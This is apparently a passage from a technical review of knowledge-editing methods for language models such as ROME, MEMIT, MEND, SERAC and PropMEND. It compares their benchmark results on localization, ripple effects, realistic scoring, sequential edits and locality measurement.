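Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer a mechanism for what Hase and colleagues observed. The vector that enters an MLP layer's second matrix has more dimensions than the vector that leaves it, so some directions in the input have no effect on the output. The input's values along those directions can still differ between subjects. A rank-one edit can use these differences to detect the Eiffel Tower and add "Rome" to the output, even if the layer previously contributed nothing to the answer.

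In GPT-2 XL, they found that ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 closely resemble an intervention of this kind. When they removed the part of the edits that lies in the ignored directions, the rewrite score dropped below 0.001. They do not count this against ROME, since an editor is supposed to change the model, but it is a mistake to conclude from a working edit that the layer stored the fact.

Wang and Veitch (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a chat model, by editing attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer. An earlier method had selected the 16 of the model's 1,024 heads that best separate true from false answers. With that method's own edits, these heads clearly beat random sets of 16. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set, random heads often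 did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to an edit with no restriction on heads. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of these were each enough to get similar results.

The experiment did not test facts in MLP layers, so it does not directly refute Meng and colleagues. But it suggests a weakness in their comparison of layers and tokens. ROME's edits may work best at the traced site because ROME's way of computing an edit suits that site, and a different editor's results might have varied less across layers and tokens.

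### Other ways to choose the place

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing but not about localization in general. Causal tracing measures only the effect on the final answer, so they thought it would favor the parts that extract a fact and put it into words. They searched instead for the layers that look the fact up. For a dataset of athletes and their sports, they trained a simple classifier to predict the sport from the model's internal vectors, and chose the MLP layers where its accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those layers, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to make the models name a different sport for selected athletes.

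The difference showed up when they switched to multiple-choice questions, where edits to the lookup layers beat edits elsewhere by more than 40 percent in accuracy on the new answer. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. As much as 63 percent of the old answers came back after edits placed by causal tracing, against about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers. After the causal-tracing edits, a classifier could still identify the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly, so the old information remained in the model even though its answers had changed.

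Guo and colleagues present this as a reply to Hase and colleagues, though the two studies measure different things. Hase and colleagues tested whether a trace predicts how far an edit raises the new answer's probability, and editing almost any layer can raise it. Guo and colleagues tested whether the old fact is gone, and for that the location does seem to matter. But when the task was to make the model say that every player of one sport plays golf, most choices of location did about equally well. They also needed manual analysis to find the lookup layers and used the same layers for a whole set of facts, so the method doesn't pick a layer for each fact.

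For ROME-style edits, there may be little to gain from locating the fact first. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) tried every layer for every fact, using a corrected version of ROME. On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, the best layer for each fact gave a rewrite accuracy of 1.000, and the best single layer for all facts gave 0.987. The gap was larger on longer biographical texts, at 0.890 against 0.826. The best layer differed between models but was largely the same across datasets.

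To find a good layer to edit quickly, they compute two gradients at each layer, one for the old answer and one for the new, and take their dot product. They then choose the layer with the highest total over a sample of edits. This ran 30 to 60 times faster than trying all the layers. On GPT-2 XL, edits at the layers chosen this way scored 1.94 percent higher overall, on average, than edits at layers chosen by causal tracing, which beat layers chosen at random. So averaged traces give a usable layer for a model as a whole, but searching directly for a good place to edit works slightly better.

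In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) already chose which layers to edit by measuring the results of edits, because the best layers overlapped with the tracing site without matching it exactly. That site, the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, was the same in newer GPT-style models and in models that fill in masked words in any order.

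An editor descended from MEND now also selects layers for each fact. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply a MEND-style hypernetwork to models that handle both images and text. For each edit, they choose the layers in the upper half of the model that most increase the probability of the new answer. Their full system outperformed earlier editors, but it also includes a classifier that, like SERAC's, determines when an edit applies. Because the chosen layers already raise the probability of the new answer, even this fact-by-fact choice does not require finding where the model stores the old answer.

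## Where the tests disagree, and how well edits correct a model

When Meng and colleagues compared ROME with MEND on GPT-2 XL in 2022, which method scored higher depended on the dataset. The table gives the scores in percent. The standard version of MEND was trained on continuing Wikipedia text, and the retrained version was trained on the dataset being tested.

| Editor | zsRE, rewordings | CounterFact, rewordings | CounterFact, similar subjects | CounterFact, overall |
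|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| MEND, standard | 65.3 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND, retrained | 99.3 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | under 90 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Much of the reversal comes from the locality questions. On zsRE they are random, and accuracy on them stayed between 23 and 25 percent whichever editor Meng's group used, about the same as for the unedited model. CounterFact's questions reveal more of the damage because they are about subjects similar to the edited one. After an edit by the retrained MEND, the model found the true answer about a similar subject more probable than the new one only 5.5 percent of the time.

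The overall score is the harmonic mean of reliability, generalization and locality, which is low whenever one of the three is low. The ordinary average is about 67.5 for both versions of MEND, so retraining gained about as much on rewordings as it lost on similar subjects, but the harmonic mean fell from 57.9 to 14.9. On zsRE, the same kind of retraining appears only to help because the random questions used there don't measure the loss on similar subjects. Unlike MEND, ROME isn't trained on either dataset.

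CounterFact's looser standard of success also affects the results, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. If an edited model gave Glasgow a probability of 2 percent and Ankara 1 percent, the edit would count as a success even if the model's actual answer were Istanbul. This standard probably helped MEND more than ROME. On rewordings, the new answer led the old one by an average of 12 percentage points after a standard MEND edit and 63 after a ROME edit.

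Later in 2022, in the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. MEMIT scored 85.8 overall, ROME 50.3 and MEND 23.1, while the unedited model scored 22.4. MEND's edits had left the model almost unchanged. ROME, which they had to apply 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50 on reliability, generalization and locality, as expected if the edited model preferred one answer or the other at random. Fine-tuning beat ROME and MEND with 67.6, but the fine-tuned model could no longer write usable text. MEMIT took over seven hours to make the edits, compared with 98 seconds for MEND.

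### All four editors in one test

Neither group's papers compare SERAC with the locate-and-edit methods. Mitchell's group did not test ROME, and Meng's group left SERAC out of the MEMIT comparison because SERAC's code was not yet public. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ran the same tests on all four editors, using GPT-J.

| Test (percent) | SERAC | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
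|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, generalization | 90.0 | 97.7 | 94.9 | 87.2 |
| CounterFact, reliability | 99.8 | 73.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| CounterFact, generalization | 99.4 | 74.2 | 86.6 | 73.1 |
| CounterFact, locality | 98.9 | 93.8 | 93.6 | 97.2 |
| One-step consequences | 5.5 | 11.3 | 50.9 | 52.7 |
| Commonsense tasks | 74.8 | 48.9 | 52.1 | 74.6 |

SERAC did best on CounterFact and worst on questions about the consequences of an edit. For example, after an edit changes the university Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the model should answer that he was in Ann Arbor rather than Dublin during his studies. SERAC's score of 5.5 percent on these questions suggests that the skill it showed on QA-hard doesn't carry over to other kinds of inference. Yao and colleagues blame both the classifier and the limited ability of the small model that answers in-scope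 questions.

In Yao and colleagues' test, MEND's locality on CounterFact equals ROME's, whereas Meng's group found 53.9 percent for MEND and 78.9 percent for ROME on the same model. Yao and colleagues count how often a prediction stays the same, while Meng's group checks whether the model still rates the old answer as more likely than the new one. The groups may also have trained MEND differently. In a harder version of the test, which puts the edited fact before a question about a similar subject, MEND scored lowest, at 33 percent, compared with 50 percent for ROME and 60 percent for MEMIT.

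How well ROME and MEMIT worked depended on the model. Both invert a matrix computed from the layer's usual keys, and in OPT-13B that matrix has no inverse. On that model, reliability on zsRE was 22 percent for ROME and 8 percent for MEMIT, although ROME reached 99 percent on the larger GPT-NeoX.

### Ripple effects

Yao and colleagues tested single steps of inference. Two other benchmarks from 2023 look at consequences more closely.

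Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the RippleEdits benchmark from Wikidata facts. It covers 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, with roughly 19 to 27 questions per edit. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, and it should name Carminowe when asked for the siblings of "Prince Roger Nelson" or of the founder of Paisley Park Records. It should still name Tyka Nelson as Prince's sister, and its answer about who his mother is should stay the same.

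The test is lenient because it includes only edits that worked and questions the model could answer beforehand. Even so, average accuracy after weight edits ranged from 38 to 66 percent. On GPT-2 XL, MEND was better than ROME and MEMIT at logical consequences such as the reversed sibling relation (39 percent against 27 and 29). It was much worse at combining the edit with another fact (14 to 17 percent against 35 to 39 for the other two).

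Cohen and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. When ROME failed on LLaMA, the model gave its old answer only about a fifth of the time. More often it responded that the answer was unknown, or produced something wrong or irrelevant. Many of these failures are therefore new damage from the edit rather than a correction that didn't spread.

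*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests longer chains of facts, with questions that need two to four facts, at least one of which an edit has changed. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The model must then name the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. A second set of questions uses real changes between 2021 and 2023, such as Rishi Sunak becoming prime minister. The table shows results for GPT-J when prompted to reason step by step. The unedited model is scored on the old answers.

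| Editor | Invented edits recalled | Chains with invented edits | Chains with real changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 11.7 | 38.2 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 11.8 | 4.8 |
| MeLLo | – | 38.9 | 85.9 |

MEMIT recalled the most edits when the facts were invented, but it was no better than MEND at using them. On real changes, MEND was far ahead of the other weight editors. Zhong and colleagues suggest this may be because it happens to handle relations like "head of state" well. The set of real changes covers only six kinds of relation.

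MQuAKE also introduces MeLLo, which keeps edits in a memory as SERAC does but needs no training. It prompts the model to split each question into steps, answer each step, and compare the answer with the closest stored fact. With the edits from all 1,868 real-change examples applied at once, GPT-J answered 31 percent of the chains correctly using MeLLo, 5 percent after MEND and none after MEMIT. MeLLo leaves the reasoning to the model, so it benefits from a stronger one, and with GPT-3.5 it reached 86 percent.

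### Training an editor on consequences

MEND's training rewards the right answer to a rewording, so it gives the editor little reason to learn anything about consequences. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, replaced the rewording in MEND's loss with questions that follow from the new fact:

L = −(1/P) Σ log p_edited(answer | question),

where the sum runs over P such questions. They also take the gradient from the whole sentence stating the fact, and edit lower layers than MEND does.

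Some RippleEdits questions have answers that already appear in the edit, so a model can get them right by copying. On the rest, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 9.2 percent before editing, 8.2 after MEND, 12.7 after MEMIT and 22.4 after PropMEND. Putting the fact in the prompt also gave 22.4. Even the best scores are low, partly because many of the questions concern obscure people and places that the model has learned nothing about.

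They therefore built a second test around well-known entities. For example, they might edit in the claim that a fictional man was born in the United States, then ask the model for the currency of his country of birth. The table shows accuracy in percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Entities and relations in the questions | None | MEND | PropMEND | Fact in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
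| Both seen in the editor's training | 8.0 | 12.3 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| New entities | 6.8 | 9.9 | 34.7 | 59.4 |
| New relations | 10.5 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 58.6 |
| Both new | 9.1 | 10.9 | 17.7 | 51.9 |

PropMEND matches the prompt only on familiar material. A larger editor, with 3.4 billion parameters (more than the model it edits) and trained on 30,000 examples, raised the score in the top row to 98.5 percent but in the bottom row only to 17.8 percent. The experiment supports Mitchell's view that an editor can learn how far a correction should reach, but it also suggests that what the editor learns depends closely on its training examples. When Liu, Durrett and Choi put rewordings back into the loss of a smaller version of PropMEND, accuracy on familiar material fell from 56.7 to 10.6 percent.

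The PropMEND paper tested only single edits and short answers. In preliminary trials with longer answers, PropMEND tended to make the model's writing worse.

### Letting the model write its own answer

Many published scores rely on teacher forcing, in which the tester scores each token of an answer while feeding the model the correct earlier tokens. If the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the edited model starts with "Albert", the tester marks that token wrong, supplies "Wilhelm", and gives credit if the model continues with "Conrad Röntgen". The tester also stops the model once its answer is as long as the correct one, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't supply the correct tokens or tell when to stop the model.

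In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They edited models on ordinary trivia questions the models had got wrong, and changed the scoring one step at a time. The results below are for single edits to Llama-3-8B. Each row keeps the scoring changes from the rows above it.

| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, share of tokens that match | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 |
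| Instructions added before the question | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 |
| Another model judges the answer right or wrong | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 |
| Model decides when to stop | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 |

The largest drop comes at the last step because edited models often give the right answer and then repeat it, or add something irrelevant or false. One correctly answered that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st", then added "ends at noon on April 2nd". Some of this extra text would be easy to trim, so the last row understates how often an edit puts the right answer first, but a model that contradicts the correction a few words later has still failed.

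Under the realistic scoring on Llama-2-7b-chat, ROME scored 0.585, MEMIT 0.552 and MEND 0.333, all below the 0.611 of a version of fine-tuning. All three editors had scored above 0.92 under the usual scoring. On Mistral-7B they were almost level, at 0.54 to 0.56, so their ranking also depends on the model. The study's headline average of 38.5 percent includes two other methods that add new parameters to the model and mostly failed.

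Teacher forcing may also explain why models edited with ROME and MEMIT answered about half of Yao's consequence questions correctly but so few of MQuAKE's chains. Yang and colleagues cite Yao's evaluation as an example of the older, teacher-forced scoring, while Zhong's group let the models write their own answers for MQuAKE. The chains are also longer, so scoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

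### One edit after another

A maintained model receives corrections over months, and each edit has to keep working after later ones are made. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row to three models and then tested all the edits. Under realistic scoring, ROME, MEMIT and MEND each got at most 0.2 percent of the edited questions right and almost all unrelated questions wrong. Fine-tuning kept 23 to 53 percent of its edits but also ruined most answers to unrelated questions.

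This seems to contradict MEMIT's 85.8 for 10,000 edits. But Meng's group made those edits in a single batch, for which MEMIT computes a joint solution, and only required the new answer to be more probable than the old one. In the experiments by Yang's group, MEMIT also did best when all the edits were made together, although no method they tried in batches reached 30 percent for 1,000 edits. When they gave MEMIT five batches of 20 edits, the first batch worked well initially but deteriorated with each later batch.

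This study did not include SERAC. In Yao's sequential test, which went up to 100 edits under the older scoring, SERAC stayed stable while ROME and MEND declined, as expected given that it stores edits as separate memory entries.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric account of the damage. A layer's output vectors vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. If an edit shifts the output by c along a direction, the relative change is

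R = |c| / s,

where s is the typical size of the output along that direction. A shift of 0.01 is negligible where s is 10, but where s is 0.001 it is ten times the normal signal. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest s is more than 100 million times the smallest. After 1,000 MEMIT edits in a row, the largest relative changes in that layer were indeed concentrated in the weak directions.

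Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't show that the weak directions matter for the model's answers. The evidence that editing harms general ability comes from their experiments, which include mathematical reasoning. Weight editing consistently damaged the models' core abilities, and a simple system that retrieves the new fact and gives it to the model did better than every weight editor in every condition they tried. Yao's commonsense scores from 2023 had also suggested that ROME and MEND harm general ability, though MEMIT did well on that test.

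### What counts as unchanged

The damage is hard to measure. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an unedited 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions. Its answers matched the dataset on 33 percent of them. Under teacher forcing, it got 40.6 percent of the answer tokens right on those questions and 37.6 percent on the rest. Many tokens are easy to guess from the ones before, as "Institute of Technology" is after "Massachusetts". A model could therefore forget most of these facts with little effect on its locality score.

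CounterFact has a different weakness because it compares only two answers. If an edit lowers the probability the model gives to Ankara as AnadoluJet's headquarters, the test detects this only if Glasgow becomes more probable than Ankara. Liu, Xu and colleagues propose comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, which requires no reference answer. The simplest version uses the KL divergence, which has been part of MEND's training loss since 2021. In their experiments, such measures tracked the strength of an editor's built-in protection for other facts much more closely than the usual scores did.

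### Correcting a fact and correcting a disposition

Any test of ripple effects assumes that someone knows which answers an edit should change. In one of Cohen's examples, an invented edit makes London the capital of France. The edit does not settle whether the model should conclude that London is in France or that France has its capital abroad, or whether Britain now needs a new capital. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing*, treat editing as a case of belief revision, which philosophers have debated for decades without agreeing on a solution. They list working out an edit's far-reaching consequences as one of the field's open problems.

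When an edit reflects a real change, evaluators can check the answers to related questions against the facts, but those answers may not follow from the edit alone. Someone who learns only that Messi has joined Inter Miami should think it likely, though not certain, that he now lives in the United States. Benchmarks usually mark such an answer right or wrong. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues instead built a test that uses an idealized Bayesian reasoner to determine how probable each belief should be after the edit.

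All of this evidence concerns facts, mostly ones that link a subject to an object by a named relation. Meng's group excluded mathematical, procedural and linguistic knowledge from its claims for MEMIT, and Yao's group left opinions and personality for later work. There is much less evidence on correcting a disposition, meaning how a model tends to behave across many topics. The closest is SERAC's success on ConvSent, where each edit changed a small chatbot's attitude to one topic. ROME and MEMIT have no obvious way to correct a disposition, because the key they edit comes from the name of a subject, such as "Space Needle", whereas a tendency to flatter the user can appear in a conversation about any subject.
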